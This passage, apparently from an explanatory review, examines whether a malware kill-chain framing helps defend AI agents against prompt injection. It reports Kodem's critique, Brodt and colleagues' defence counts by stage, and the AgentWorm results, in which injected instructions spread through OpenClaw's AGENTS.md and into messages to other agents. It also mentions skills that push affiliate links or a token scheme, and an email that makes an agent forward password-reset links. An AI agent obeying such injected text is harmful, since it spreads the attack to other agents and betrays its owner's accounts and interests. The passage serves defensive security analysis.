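The comparison is weakest for skills that do commercial harm, such as money-radar with its affiliate links and letssendit with its token scheme. Like malware, they used software to act against people's interests, but calling them malware does not help anyone decide whether the advice was dishonest or whether investors understood the offer. Those are questions about fraud, and they would arise even if a human adviser had made the recommendations.

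### Does the framing help defenders?

In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), the security company Kodem accepts that an injection is only the start of an attack but calls the malware analogy imprecise. There is no executable file, persistence is often uncertain, and the damage depends on what the application allows. Kodem worries that developers who focus on jailbreaks will try to make the model more obedient instead of limiting its tools. Many harmful actions need no jailbreak, as the Cline case showed.

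Kodem sells application security software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to application design. Its January 2026 review also covers an earlier version of the paper, which had only five stages. The current version adds reconnaissance and command and control but still omits the attacker's preparations before the injection, which Kodem considers a serious gap. Attackers might gain less from practising on their own copy of an agent if its defences differed between installations.

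Kodem also asks whether two analysts would assign the same stages to the same attack. The paper's own counts give some reason for doubt. It lists five attacks from 2024 as having persistence in one place and six in another, and it gives both two and three as the number that reached five stages that year. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* treats the kill chain as one optional way to describe how an attack operates. The scheme in *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies attacks by their wording, covers many jailbreaks but not persistence, command and control, or lateral movement. The kill chain is therefore more useful for describing what an attack does over time than for explaining why a model obeys it.

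Brodt and colleagues agree with Kodem on the main practical point, which is that some injections can be expected to succeed and developers should limit what happens next. Brodt and colleagues argue that dividing an attack into stages shows where those limits are missing. They list seven kinds of defence against the final harmful action, but only three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

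*AgentWorm* offers the best evidence that thinking about attacks in stages can help. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands OpenClaw could run, they blocked every harmful action in their tests. But the instructions still got into AGENTS.md in 75 per cent of trials and into messages to other agents in 70 per cent, almost as often as before. An agent could therefore infect others without doing any visible damage itself, and a developer who checked only for harm would think the attack had failed.

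OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the infection completely because changes to AGENTS.md never reached the real file. Written warnings were much less effective, and even the strictest lowered the attack's overall success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. The researchers found 50 configuration files on GitHub from active installations or owners' backups, and none had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result is consistent with OpenClaw's default, which leaves the sandbox off.

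Defences against the middle stages don't stop an attack that skips those stages. Of the 36 attacks in the review, 14 involved no reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, or lateral movement. An email that makes an agent forward password-reset links can also do its harm in a single run, so preventing the agent from remembering the email or passing it to other agents would not protect the owner's accounts.
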